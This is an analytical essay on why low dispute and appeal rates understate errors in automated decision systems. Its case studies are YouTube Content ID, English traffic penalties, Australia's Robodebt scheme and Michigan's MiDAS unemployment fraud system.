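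A better-supported explanation is that people and software handle different cases. YouTube says rightsholders make manual claims on videos that automated detection missed, either because the uploader altered the material to evade it or because the video used only a brief part of the work. Brief uses are more likely to be lawful quotation or commentary, so the uploader has more grounds to dispute the claim. According to YouTube's first transparency report, on early 2021, when it is unclear whether a match warrants a claim, the system can put it in a queue of pending claims. Automated claims therefore cover the clearest matches, and much of the harder work is left to people. For this reason alone, manual claims could draw twice as many disputes, even if people and software were equally accurate on the same video.

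Manual claims may also fall on videos that matter more to their uploaders. Someone who searches by hand presumably looks for videos with an audience, while the software also claims videos that hardly anyone watches. Uploaders of those videos have little reason to dispute a claim over a few cents of advertising revenue.

Uploaders may also defer to the machine and assume that an automated match must be right. The dispute rates fit this explanation, but no better than they fit the others, and RAND's survey respondents were more willing to challenge an algorithm than a person. YouTube's figures also don't show whether uploaders knew which kind of claim they had received. The figures therefore don't establish TorrentFreak's suggestion that "human intervention triggers more complaints." To separate these explanations, YouTube would have to publish dispute outcomes by type of claim and have someone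 review a random sample of both types without knowing which was which.

### Few disputes, many of them successful

When YouTube published its first figures, it emphasized how few claims were disputed, particularly those made with automatic detection tools. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, objected that YouTube was treating the low dispute rate as proof that errors were rare. According to EFF, many creators with a good case do not dispute claims because they fear for their channels. Creators can lose their accounts after several strikes, and those who make videos for a living have no comparable platform to move to.

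EFF's evidence is what creators told it. Chris Person, who makes a series of video game clips called "Highlight Reel", had to rebuild his channel after he lost his job at the website Kotaku, and said he would do anything to avoid rebuilding it again. A music reviewer accepts every claim, and loses most or all of the direct income from the videos, to avoid months of fighting. We cannot tell from these accounts how many disputes fear prevents. Some creators may overestimate the danger, but exaggerated fear deters disputes as much as justified fear does.

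Removal requests made through YouTube's public web form offer a rough check on EFF's account. Uploaders contested 9.9% of these removals in 2025, about 19 times the rate for Content ID claims. This fits EFF's account, because when uploaders object to a removal, the video is already down and the channel usually has its strike, so they risk less by objecting and have more to win back. It also fits the explanation that people will fight for a video but not for its advertising revenue. The web form is open to anyone, and YouTube judged over 6% of the requests to be probable false claims of ownership, which would raise the rate further.

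Some creators complain outside the official process. Hallinan, Reynolds and Rothenstein (2024), in *Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance*, studied videos in which YouTubers describe a copyright claim and challenge it in public. A callout counts as a dispute only if the creator also files one, so the dispute rate can leave out errors that a creator has explained to thousands of viewers.

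The success rate of disputes doesn't measure how many claims were wrong either. If uploaders dispute 5,000 of a million claims and win 3,350, the success rate is 67%. The error rate could be 0.3%, if only those 3,350 claims were wrong and every affected uploader noticed and filed a dispute. It could also be 10%, if 100,000 claims were wrong and uploaders successfully disputed about 3% of them. YouTube would publish the same figures in both cases.

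An uploader wins a dispute when the claimant releases the claim or fails to answer in time, so a win doesn't show that anyone found the claim to be wrong. A company with many disputes over small sums may let correct claims expire because defending them isn't worth the staff time. Claimants also sometimes uphold bad claims, and YouTube counts those disputes as losses for the uploader. The 75% success rate on appeal suggests that claimants often fail to defend their rejections when an uploader persists, although uploaders who persist probably have stronger cases.

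In 2025, uploaders won about 8.7 million disputes because the claimant gave up the claim or did not reply. Those disputes involved only 0.35% of claims, but if even a tenth of the disputed claims were mistakes, uploaders had to correct 870,000 wrong claims themselves.

### Camera penalties and parking tickets

Councils in England penalise many traffic offences with a *penalty charge notice*. The motorist can object to the council and, if it rejects a formal objection, appeal for free to an independent adjudicator. Unlike Content ID's claimants, the adjudicator has no stake in the outcome. London has its own tribunal, and the Traffic Penalty Tribunal covers the rest of England and Wales.

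The Traffic Penalty Tribunal's *Annual Report 2025–26* explains that wardens usually issue parking penalties, while councils use approved cameras for "moving traffic" offences such as banned turns. Bus-lane penalties also normally rely on cameras. Camera enforcement is less automated than Content ID because council staff may check the footage before sending a penalty, though the tribunal's figures do not show how carefully they check it.

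The 2025–26 report gives the number of appeals but not the number of penalties, so it can't provide an appeal rate. The Traffic Penalty Tribunal's *Annual Statistics Report 2017/18* (2020) has both. Camden Council's *Annual Parking Report 2025* (2025) also has both, for one London borough, and the table pools its figures for the five financial years from 2019/20 to 2023/24. The last column leaves out cases that the parties settled by agreement.

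| | Penalties | Appeals | Appeals per 1,000 penalties | Share won by motorist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England outside London, parking | 4,591,649 | 9,566 | 2.1 | 59% |
| England outside London, bus lanes | 1,489,800 | 4,322 | 2.9 | 65% |
| Camden, parking | 872,933 | 3,205 | 3.7 | 37% |
| Camden, bus lanes | 44,573 | 319 | 7.2 | 43% |
| Camden, moving traffic | 355,845 | 2,201 | 6.2 | 32% |

(Camden's figures count appeals that ended in a decision. Its report also prints appeal rates, but some of them do not match its own counts, so the table uses the counts. It leaves out 2024/25 because the parking row for that year appears to contain the totals for all penalties.)

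Motorists outside London appealed against bus-lane penalties at about 1.4 times the rate for parking tickets. Parking had a slightly higher appeal rate in 2007/08, but bus lanes had the higher rate in each of the next ten years, while the number of bus-lane penalties in England grew from 117,265 to almost 1.5 million. In Camden, the appeal rate for moving-traffic penalties was about 1.7 times the rate for parking.

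Appeal rates differ even more between camera schemes. The Dart Charge, which drivers pay to cross the Thames at Dartford, drew 8.5 appeals per 1,000 penalties in 2016/17 and 4.6 a year later. Merseyflow, a similar scheme for bridges over the Mersey, drew 9.3 in 2017/18, its first year of enforcement. Motorists won nearly all of the Merseyflow appeals, mostly because the authority chose not to contest them. Moving-traffic cameras in Wales drew 2.0 in 2017/18. If cameras made people more likely to appeal, we would expect less variation between schemes.

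The outcomes do not show that cameras are clearly better or worse than wardens either. The next table uses the tribunal's figures for 2025–26 and those in London Tribunals' *Annual Report 2024–2025* (2025). The right-hand column excludes appeals the council did not contest.

| | Won by motorist, all decided appeals | Won by motorist, contested appeals only |
|---|---|---|
| Outside London, parking | 40% | 22% |
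| Outside London, bus lanes | 41% | 15% |
| Outside London, moving traffic | 34% | 17% |
| London, parking | 49% | 29% |
| London, bus lanes | 55% | 35% |
| London, moving traffic | 40% | 24% |

Motorists do somewhat worse against moving-traffic penalties than against parking tickets. For bus lanes, the result depends on the city and on whether we include uncontested appeals. Small differences deserve little weight, because the published numbers are not always reliable. London Tribunals reports 16,351 decided moving-traffic appeals, but its totals add up only with 20,272, the number used in the table. Outside London, the Traffic Penalty Tribunal reported 2,555 successful bus-lane appeals for 2024–25, but a year later reported 1,337 for the same period.

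A penalty can be overturned even when the camera or warden made no mistake. Councils often drop a case because the motorist has sent new evidence, such as proof that they had already sold the car. The camera had read the number plate correctly, and the council had no way of knowing about the sale. Many London appeals depend on technical faults in the council's notices. But adjudicators cannot cancel a penalty out of sympathy, so they may refuse an appeal from someone with a very good excuse.

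### What else differs between a camera and a warden

Most challenges never reach a tribunal. Southend City Council's *Annual parking and enforcement report 2024* covers 78,540 parking penalties in 2024–25. Motorists challenged 25,095 of them informally, almost a third, and the council cancelled 6,405 at that stage. It then received 3,198 formal objections and cancelled another 2,151 penalties. Only 54 cases went to the tribunal. Counting only tribunal cases would put the share of penalties contested at one in 1,450, far below the actual share of at least one in three or four.

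The early stages also differ by type of penalty. A driver who finds a parking ticket on the windscreen can challenge it informally before the council sends a formal notice. A moving-traffic penalty normally arrives by post, and in London the motorist's first challenge to it is a formal objection. Croydon Council's *TMA Accounts 2024 to 2025* (2026) reports that the council cancelled 3.1% of its on-street parking tickets after informal challenges, and almost no moving-traffic penalties. It accepted 1.8% of the 27,536 formal objections to moving-traffic penalties and 4.4% of the 5,899 to on-street parking tickets. Councils therefore settle many parking disputes before a right of appeal arises, while an objection to a camera penalty starts one step closer to the tribunal, which alone could explain the higher appeal rate for cameras.

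The amount at stake also affects whether people contest a penalty. Camden halves the penalty for people who pay within 14 days, and renews the offer if it rejects an informal challenge made in that time. Anyone who takes the challenge further risks paying the full amount, as MoneySavingExpert (2018) warned its readers. In Southend, motorists paid 60% of penalties at the discounted rate, and some of them must have had a case but decided not to risk losing the discount. Bus-lane and moving-traffic offences in Camden carry the higher rate of penalty, which gives people more reason to appeal.

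A windscreen ticket and a letter also give people different chances to notice a mistake. A driver who finds a ticket can check the sign and photograph the road markings. A letter comes later and goes to the vehicle's registered keeper, who may not have been driving. But camera footage can settle the matter. The Traffic Penalty Tribunal notes that some motorists withdraw their appeals after viewing the council's evidence, particularly CCTV. In 2025–26 motorists withdrew 1.0% of parking appeals, 2.3% of bus-lane appeals and 2.5% of moving-traffic appeals. Access to the footage before appealing probably also prevents some unfounded appeals (the f in the complaint formula).

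Footage does not help victims of number plate cloning, in which another vehicle carries a copy of someone's plate. The camera reads the plate correctly, and the council writes to the wrong person, sometimes repeatedly. The victim knows at once that the penalty is wrong and has a strong reason to contest it. But London's adjudicators report that the victim's only evidence is often the reference number of a police report that neither the adjudicators nor the council can open.

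The offences also differ. Drivers need time to learn a new restriction, and the tribunal thinks appeals about clean air zones have fallen recently because drivers are more familiar with them. Something similar may have happened in Camden, where moving-traffic penalties rose from 32,082 in 2019/20 to 117,431 in 2023/24, while appeals per 1,000 fell from 10.6 to 4.6. The council may also have issued more penalties in places where drivers had few grounds for appeal. One street can affect a whole council's figures. Parsons Mead in Croydon produced 40,123 penalties in a year, roughly an eighth of the borough's total. If the signs on such a street were defective, thousands of penalties would be wrong for the same reason.

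The published figures can't separate these influences. The tribunals classify penalties by offence, not by who or what detected it, and some parking penalties come from cameras. The Traffic Penalty Tribunal's online tool, *Appeals Data*, covers penalties and appeals for each authority, but shows zero penalties where a council has not supplied the number. It also leaves out objections councils settle themselves. Dover District Council, for example, could not fill that gap. In reply to a request for a year's figures, it said that it held no count of formal objections and no breakdown of challenges by offence.

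The most useful comparison would be within parking, because councils can use either cameras or wardens to penalise some of the same parking offences outside schools and on red routes, where stopping is restricted. Comparing the numbers of penalties, informal challenges, formal objections and appeals for each method would hold the offence constant. It still couldn't separate the effect of the camera from that of receiving a letter instead of a ticket, unless some wardens' penalties were also sent by post. Finding out which method makes more mistakes would require checking a random sample of uncontested penalties.

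## Robodebt: challenges that succeeded and changed nothing

A successful appeal helps other people affected by the same error only if someone passes the ruling on to those who make the decisions, and they act on it. This did not happen for years with Robodebt, an Australian scheme that billed hundreds of thousands of people for supposed welfare overpayments. A tribunal questioned the method behind the bills in hundreds of cases, but the government corrected individual debts and kept using the method.

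An official inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), later reconstructed the affair, and the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints its overview. Of the two government departments involved, Human Services ran the scheme and paid benefits under the name Centrelink, while Social Services handled the policy and legislation.

### From a yearly income to a debt

Australian law bases many benefits on what a person earns each fortnight, so that someone with no work in a given fortnight gets help then. Recipients declare their earnings to Centrelink. Employers give the tax office a total for the year and a period of employment, which can simply be the whole tax year. Robodebt combined these two sources with fixed rules and no machine learning:

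1. Software compared the employer's total with what the recipient had declared.
2. If the two differed, the department wrote to the recipient and told them to explain the difference online.
3. If the recipient did not reply, could not explain the difference or agreed with the employer's total, the software spread that total evenly over the fortnights in the employment period.
4. Wherever this average was too high for the benefit paid in that fortnight, the software recorded an overpayment.
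5. The department demanded the money back, often with a 10% penalty. It could deduct the debt from current benefits, take the person's tax refund or send debt collectors.

Suppose a casual worker has shifts in ten of the year's 26 fortnights, scattered through the year. She earns $2,600 in each of the ten and claims nothing. In the other 16 she earns nothing and receives a benefit of $500. Her employer reports $26,000 for the whole year, so the software assumes that she earned $1,000 every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100, an income of $1,000 leaves her entitled to only $50. (The amounts and the benefit rule are invented to keep the sums simple.)

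| | What happened | What the software assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight without work | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due | $500 | $50 |
| Benefit paid | $500 | $500 |
| Overpayment per fortnight | $0 | $450 |
| Overpayment over 16 fortnights | $0 | $7,200 |
| Debt including 10% penalty | $0 | $7,920 |

She declared everything correctly and owes nothing. The employer's total is also correct, so if she answers honestly online, she confirms it and triggers the debt. According to the Royal Commission, many recipients did this without being warned how the department would use their answer.

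Human Services had evidence of the problem before Robodebt started. In its summary of the Commission's report, later released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, the Attorney-General's Department describes a 2014 analysis in which Human Services compared averaged debts with manual calculations and found that just over 95% differed. Some of the differences may have been small, and some recipients did owe money. Still, few operators have such a direct measure of their error rate, and this one did not come from complaints.

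Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, puts the total at 794,000 debts against 526,000 people.

### What changed from the manual checks

Human Services had matched its records with the tax office's for years. Before Robodebt, a mismatch was a reason for an officer to investigate.

| | Earlier checks | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | About 20,000 files a year, chosen as the likeliest and largest overpayments | 866,857 possible overpayments from the first three tax years covered |
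| Meaning of a mismatch | A reason to investigate | A debt, unless the recipient explained it |
| Who gathered the evidence | An officer, from the file, the recipient and if necessary the employer | The recipient |
| Use of averaging | Rare, and often with the recipient's agreement | Automatic when the department had no other information that it accepted |
| Human contact | An officer contacted the recipient | A letter pointing to a website |
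| Period under review | One year at a time | Several years, going back about five |

Once the online system was fully running in late 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week, the same as the number of files officers had previously reviewed in a year.

Robodebt's most important change was to reverse the burden of proof. Someone who claims to be owed money normally has to prove it, but the department treated the mismatch as sufficient proof and left the recipient to disprove the debt. Previously, officers could find a mistake by telephoning an employer, before any debt existed and without anyone complaining. Robodebt removed this step, so correcting a false debt depended on the recipient noticing the problem and having the evidence to contest it.

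The Commission's overview gives no appeal rates for the earlier checks, so we cannot compare rates under the two arrangements, as we can for YouTube's automated and manual claims. Such a comparison would also miss the mistakes that officers corrected before making a decision.

### Why recipients paid

Many recipients never had a real chance to respond. The department wrote to the postal or online addresses it had on file, although some people had stopped claiming years before. In the 2015 pilots, about 60% did not contact the department. Some people first heard of their debt from a debt collector.

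The letters told people "You need to tell us", which sounded like a legal demand, though the department had not issued them under its legal powers to require information. Officials left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online. The later debt notices did not explain the calculation. To disprove it, recipients needed payslips from up to five years earlier, but the department had told them on its website to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed, and some recipients did not want to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits.

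People who did respond often succeeded at this first stage. About 20% of the letters sent between July and December 2016 ended without a debt, compared with about 48% under the next version of the process. By then the department had taken on staff to handle telephone enquiries. This probably helped, although the department had also changed other parts of the process.

Few cases went as far as the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government departments' decisions. In the speech *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, the Federal Court judge Emilios Kyrou (2024) cites Royal Commission figures of 431 tribunal decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned averaging and about 114 that accepted it. That is about one decision for every 1,450 debts, similar to the share of Southend's parking penalties that reached a tribunal. As in Southend, the tribunal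 figures leave out challenges settled earlier. *The Automated Welfare State* (2023) estimates that tribunal members corrected only 0.05% of Robodebts.

Every debt that rested only on averaging lacked a legal basis, yet the scheme would have looked almost free of errors to anyone who judged it by its tribunal cases alone. The Commission had no doubt that some people paid money they did not owe because they were unable, "practically or psychologically", to show that they did not owe it. Others had little choice because the department took the money out of their benefits.

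Speaking up could also be unpleasant. Ministers blurred the distinction between fraud and honest mistakes, and in 2017 the government responded to critics by using the media to single out recipients who had complained. According to the government's summary, the Commission found that the minister responsible, Alan Tudge, had abused his power by using information about recipients to discourage criticism.

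### Rulings that applied to one person

First-level tribunal hearings were private, with only the applicant present, and the tribunal did not publish its decisions. Terry Carney, a law professor and long-serving tribunal member, made one of the most important rulings in March 2017. He had put questions of law to the department and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written submission left two of his questions unanswered. Carney ruled that averaging could not prove a debt and was therefore unlawful.

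The department did what the tribunal directed in each case, usually by collecting better evidence about that person's income, but went on averaging everyone else's. It could have appealed against the tribunal's reasoning to the second level, which usually publishes its decisions, but it did not. When the same question came up in later cases, it did not tell the tribunal that it had found no grounds to challenge Carney's ruling.

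Carney told the Royal Commission that the department usually "rapidly appealed" rulings that threatened a major policy (The New Daily, *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt*, 2023). In this case its lawyers could find no error of law to appeal. According to Kyrou, they also feared publicity. A May 2018 recommendation against one challenge included a warning that it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The official in charge of appeals admitted that she had never read the 2017 ruling (The New Daily, *Official never read key robodebt ruling*, 2023). The department also pointed out that some tribunal members had accepted averaging.

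In fact, 79% of the 545 decisions had questioned it. As with YouTube's disputes, that percentage tells us little about the cases that nobody contested, but the reasoning in the rulings applies to those cases too. If an average cannot prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight, it cannot do so for people who never appealed either. One careful ruling was therefore enough to raise the question for every averaged debt, provided that somebody with authority read it.

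The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes a Federal Court judge who concluded in 2021 that the government could have spared people this hardship by heeding the rulings or appealing them to a court. Parliament has since replaced the tribunal. Its successor must publish decisions with significant legal or policy implications, must tell ministers about systemic problems, and can compel a department to attend. It also has a senior panel whose guidance most other members must take into account. Kyrou believed such a tribunal would have acted on Robodebt by March 2017, though he accepted the department could have avoided a ruling from the panel. Carney is less confident, and thinks the reforms have restored redress for individuals but do little about the structural causes of harm.

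### Warnings inside the government

Lawyers at Social Services had raised the same objection in late 2014, before the scheme existed, advising that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In January 2015 a colleague strongly advised against the proposal. Human Services officials then removed the references to averaging from the proposal but did not change the plan. The version that went to Cabinet in March 2015 stated that there would be no change in how the department assessed income, which the Royal Commission found to be false.

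More warnings followed. The table lists the main ones, with the Commission's findings on what became of them.

| Date | Warning | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Pilots showed that about 60% of recipients did not respond. | Officials drafted a brief for the head of Human Services but did not send it. |
| 2016 to January 2017 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her managers, and then the head of the department, that the scheme had serious flaws. | The head of the department did not engage with her concerns. |
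| January 2017 | The acting head of Human Services asked for legal advice on averaging. | Kathryn Campbell, the permanent head, told officials to stop work on it. |
| 2017 | The consultancy PwC all but completed a report on the scheme's deficiencies. | Campbell decided that PwC should not deliver it. |
| August 2018 | The law firm Clayton Utz advised Social Services, in draft, that the law did not permit averaging. | Social Services paid the bill but did not have the advice finalised or act on it. |
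| March 2019 | Government solicitors advised that averaging could not establish a debt in a case before the Federal Court. | The department took five months to brief the Solicitor-General for a further opinion. |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaging alone could not prove a debt. | The minister ended the practice in November. |

Taylor, like frontline staff in other agencies, saw many files. She noticed the problem and spoke up, and her warning reached the top of the department. The Commission blamed the failure to act on it on a culture that discouraged bad news and on senior officials' fear of what proper legal advice would reveal.

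The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent office that investigates government agencies, also examined the scheme in early 2017. Social Services at first withheld the 2014 legal advice. It then supplied the advice but falsely said that Human Services had since changed the proposal to meet its concerns. It also supplied a new opinion from one of its own lawyers, who wrote that the department could use averaging "as a last resort" but cited no statute or case. In April 2017 the Ombudsman published a report that criticised technical problems but concluded that the scheme's rules reflected the law. Ministers cited the report for years as proof that Robodebt was lawful, which made later complaints easier to dismiss. In 2019 the new head of Human Services persuaded the Ombudsman to remove a section on legality from a follow-up report.

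### Journalists, advocates and the courts

In December 2016 and January 2017, within months of Robodebt's full launch, newspapers and social media were full of reports of people with demonstrably false debts. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community organisations, wrote to the minister that averaging produced inaccurate debts because it ignored what people had earned each fortnight.

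In response to this pressure, the department suspended averaging for unfinished reviews from February to August 2017, made the online system easier to use and required a manual step before it calculated an averaged debt. But according to the government's summary, Tudge did nothing about averaging itself or the reversed burden of proof. By July 2017 he knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families had named the scheme as a factor, but the deaths led at most to reviews of individual cases.

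Lawyers had to bring the legal question before a court. In February 2019, Madeleine Masterton, a recipient, asked the Federal Court to review her debt. Five days later the department recalculated it. In March, the department's solicitors said it could either defend averaging and get a ruling, or use other evidence to reduce the debt to nil and hope that the case would end there. The department chose to reduce the debt. Masterton then owed nothing, but other recipients lost the chance of a ruling.

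Another recipient, Deanna Amato, went to court in June 2019. The government again tried to avoid a decision, but after the Solicitor-General's opinion its lawyers said it had no arguable defence. It settled in November, and this time the court formally declared that averaged income was not enough to establish a debt. On 19 November, shortly before the settlement became final and almost 33 months after Carney's ruling, the minister announced that the department would no longer raise debts on averaged income alone. Recipients started a class action the same day.

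A class action is harder to defeat by settling with one person, because it covers everyone affected. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose on the claim that it had unjustly enriched itself, and the government agreed to refund or cancel the debts. It repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people. Carney puts the total it had to repay or write off at $1.751 billion. The government settled the class action on the day the trial was due to start.

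### Compensation and misconduct

A second settlement in 2025 cost $548.5 million. The court approved it in June 2026, bringing the total cost to more than $2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). About 125,000 people qualify for compensation (AAP, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*). The money was still in dispute in August (Caulfield, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, 2026). In September, Parliament passed a bill to exempt the payments from tax and income tests (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026).

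Even before this settlement, Robodebt had lost money. The government had budgeted for savings of $4.77 billion. The Royal Commission estimated that the scheme saved $406 million and cost $971 million to run and wind back.

The Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. Both had kept a warning from someone who could have acted on it. The report found no corrupt conduct by the other four, who included Campbell and the former prime minister Scott Morrison, the responsible minister in 2015. The anti-corruption body did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution because key admissions would not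 be admissible in a criminal trial.

### Was the software to blame?

Some scholars see Robodebt as a failure of law and politics rather than technology. *The Automated Welfare State* argues that automation itself was not the problem, since Centrelink had long used computers to help officials and prevent errors. Carney cites a 2025 article by Paul Henman, subtitled "Why Robodebt Was Not a Techno-Failure", that blames the culture of the public service.

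The history strongly supports this view. A clerk with a calculator could have produced the same false debts, and in 2015 staff did so in a manual version of the scheme, which already relied on averaging when recipients failed to respond. After the department introduced a manual step in 2017, it still used averaging to calculate between 52% and 66% of the debts over the next three financial years. Adding a person to the process achieves little if that person has to apply the same unlawful rule. It was also people, not software, who hid legal advice from Cabinet and the Ombudsman.

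Automation enlarged an existing error and also removed the people most likely to notice it. The department had previously investigated about 20,000 files a year, and it could not have investigated hundreds of thousands in the same way. The promised savings depended on doing without the officers who looked at each file and who might have noticed that a casual worker had earned nothing in the fortnights when she claimed. The online system then worked so badly that Human Services had to hire large numbers of temporary staff, but they dealt with enquiries and process reviews, and the burden of proof stayed with the recipient.

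The government needed to let officials investigate before they raised a debt, or to make someone responsible for applying a tribunal's reasoning to all similar cases. Better software would not have fixed the scheme, because it would have calculated the same averages more reliably. Applying a tribunal's reasoning widely would have been easier than with decisions by thousands of individual officers, since the same rule had produced all the averaged debts. Once the government admitted the rule was unlawful, it could cancel those debts together.

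## Michigan's unemployment fraud system: what an audit found

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency averaged people's wages to find overpayments, as the Australian government did in Robodebt, but it also accused them of fraud. From October 2013 to August 2015 it used software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to flag suspicious claims, decide that people had committed fraud and collect the money. The state later checked more than 62,000 fraud findings that nobody had appealed, and reversed 70% of them. We can therefore estimate that appeals had missed roughly nine in ten of the wrong findings.

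### From a discrepancy to a fraud finding

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, described how MiDAS worked when it ruled on a lawsuit by five claimants. The software used "logic trees", fixed rules that the agency had supplied:

1. MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported with what claimants had declared, and flagged discrepancies.
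2. It sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, with 10 days to reply online or 14 days by post.
3. If no reply came in time, it concluded that the claimant had deliberately misled the agency. Certain answers led to the same conclusion, even if the claimant also denied giving false information on purpose.
4. It demanded repayment of the benefits, plus a penalty of two to four times as much.
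5. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, it added interest and asked for the money again. It then took the claimant's tax refunds, and the agency could take part of their wages as well.

Fraud differs from a mistake in that the person meant to deceive, and MiDAS had no way of judging that.

One of the claimants, Khadija Cole, received a decision stating that she had earned exactly $733.45 every week from early April to the end of June 2014. The agency wanted $4,706 back and added a penalty of $18,824. Cole later admitted fraud in a settlement during her bankruptcy, so we can't be sure the accusation was false. But hardly anyone with irregular work earns the same amount to the cent for 13 weeks, and Cole argued that the software had spread her income evenly across those weeks.

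A consulting firm, CSG, had advised the agency to have MiDAS recommend decisions for an examiner to review, but the agency let it decide alone. CSG had also noticed that staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought doing so was too punitive, and it recommended changing this culture. The agency's new questionnaire no longer told people the facts behind the suspicion or warned them that failing to reply would count as fraud.

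### What the review found

In August 2017, the Michigan Talent Investment Agency published the results of the state's review in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*. The review covered every fraud finding from the MiDAS period that the claimant had not appealed. MIRS News Service reported the total number of reversals.

| | Decided by computer | Referred to an investigator | All |
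|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings without an appeal | 40,195 | 22,589 | 62,784 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% | 70% |
| Number reversed | about 34,200 | about 9,900 | 43,928 |

(The first two numbers in the last row come from rounded percentages, so they don't add up exactly to the total.)

The 93% error rate often given for MiDAS comes from an earlier, partial review that Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported. By then, the state had checked 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). If those cases are among the 40,195 in the table, the reversal rate for the rest was about 74%.

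A claimant could still owe money after a reversal. In most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. Others won because nobody could prove the case against them. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), published by the Michigan agency, gives its reasons for the first 6,872 reversals among cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter, a practice that the US Department of Labor later disallowed. The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often didn't, so some of those claimants may have committed fraud.

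Other reversals involved errors that a more careful process would have caught. In 15% of the reversals, staff contacted the claimant and learned something new. In another 7.5%, the agency had received the relevant information after the decision but did not use it until the review.

The computer had started all of these cases, and staff who decided them applied the same logic trees, so the 85% and 44% reversal rates don't separate software errors from human ones. The label "staff involvement" is also doubtful. An agency witness in *Cahoo* testified that an examiner had made the findings against another claimant, Kristen Mendyk, but the file showed the word "batch", which marked automatic changes, beside steps completed within seconds of each other between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. In May 2017 the agency put the number of cases with staff involvement at about 28,000, but three months later it reported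 22,589. The lower reversal rate suggests that investigators prevented some errors, though it may also reflect which cases the computer sent them.

### How many of the wrong findings people appealed

Besides the 62,784 findings without an appeal, the state counted 4,955 that claimants had appealed to a conclusion. The contest rate was therefore 7.3%.

The number of successful appeals is less certain. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that Michigan's Auditor General found judges upheld the agency's decision in 8% of fraud appeals. In the other 92%, they reversed or modified the decision, dismissed the case or sent it back to the agency, and some of those outcomes may not have been wins for the claimant. The next table therefore uses several assumptions about how many of the 4,955 appeals concerned wrong findings. Each row adds that number to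 the 43,928 reversals to get the total wrong findings.

| Share of appeals that concerned wrong findings | Wrong findings appealed | As a share of all wrong findings |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4,955 | 10.1% |
| 92%, all those that judges did not uphold | 4,559 | 9.4% |
| 70%, as among findings without an appeal | 3,467 | 7.3% |
| 41%, the rate at which judges reversed or modified agency decisions of all kinds in the year to September 2016 | 2,032 | 4.4% |

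Even if every appeal was justified, about 90% of the wrong findings went unappealed. The estimate depends more on which findings we count as wrong than on how many appeals were justified. If half of the reversals in the review reflected only missing evidence, and 92% of the appeals were justified, people appealed 17% of the wrong findings. The state did not separate appeals in computer cases from those in investigator cases, so we can't tell whether people were less likely to challenge the fully automated findings.

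Few people appealed, but the outcomes were a good warning. Judges upheld the agency in only 8% of fraud appeals, compared with 21% of appeals that did not involve fraud. A high overturn rate can't show how many uncontested decisions are wrong, but it is a strong reason to check some of them. A random sample of 100 findings that no one appealed would probably have contained about 70 that the agency could not defend.

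### Why so few people appealed

Many people did not know that the agency had accused them. MiDAS examined claims from the previous six years, according to an earlier *Cahoo* opinion in the Caselaw Access Project, so it sent questionnaires to people who had long stopped receiving benefits. Some went to online accounts they no longer used, and the system failed to send others. Teddy Broe missed his notices for this reason, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). He wrote to the agency in April 2015, nine months after its decision, and it took his tax refunds in May. The agency rejected his appeal as too late, then reconsidered and decided in his favour in November.

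Paper notices also failed to reach some people. The agency wrote to Mendyk at an address she had left, and several later letters came back undeliverable. It still collected almost $6,000 from her wages and tax refunds. Michelle Davison said she learned of the accusation only when she lost her federal tax refund; she appealed late and won.

Claimants were sometimes partly at fault. They had agreed to keep their addresses current and check their accounts, and Patti Jo Cahoo admitted occasionally deleting the agency's emails. Hyon Pak said he knew nothing until he lost his tax refund, but someone had opened his online account on the day the notices appeared. The court later dismissed his claim. Still, people who no longer receive benefits have little reason to expect important news from an unemployment office, and the emails only asked them to check their accounts.

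Claimants who did read the notices had trouble understanding them. The agency sent two with the same title and form number but different contents. One gave the agency's reasons for thinking it had overpaid the claimant, but neither gave its reasons for believing the claimant had lied. The notices described the right to appeal within 30 days but omitted the possibility of a late appeal for good cause. Most claimants learned of the decision after the deadline had passed, according to Justia's summary of a federal appeal ruling, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019).

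Calling the agency was not much help. In another opinion in the *Cahoo* case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan recorded that collections staff told people with questions about appeals to hang up and call customer service, because the agency did not transfer calls between its toll-free numbers. The head of the collections unit had no power to stop a collection.

Grant Bauserman met every deadline but still lost his tax refund. In December 2014 the agency told him he owed $19,910. He appealed online, and the hearings office sent the case back to the agency, which took the refund in June 2015. The agency considered his evidence and canceled the decision only at the end of September.

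Among the first cases with staff involvement to be reversed, the agency owed a refund in only 13%, often because it had not yet collected any of the penalty. People who had not lost a tax refund or seen their pay cheque shrink could easily remain unaware that they had been accused of fraud.

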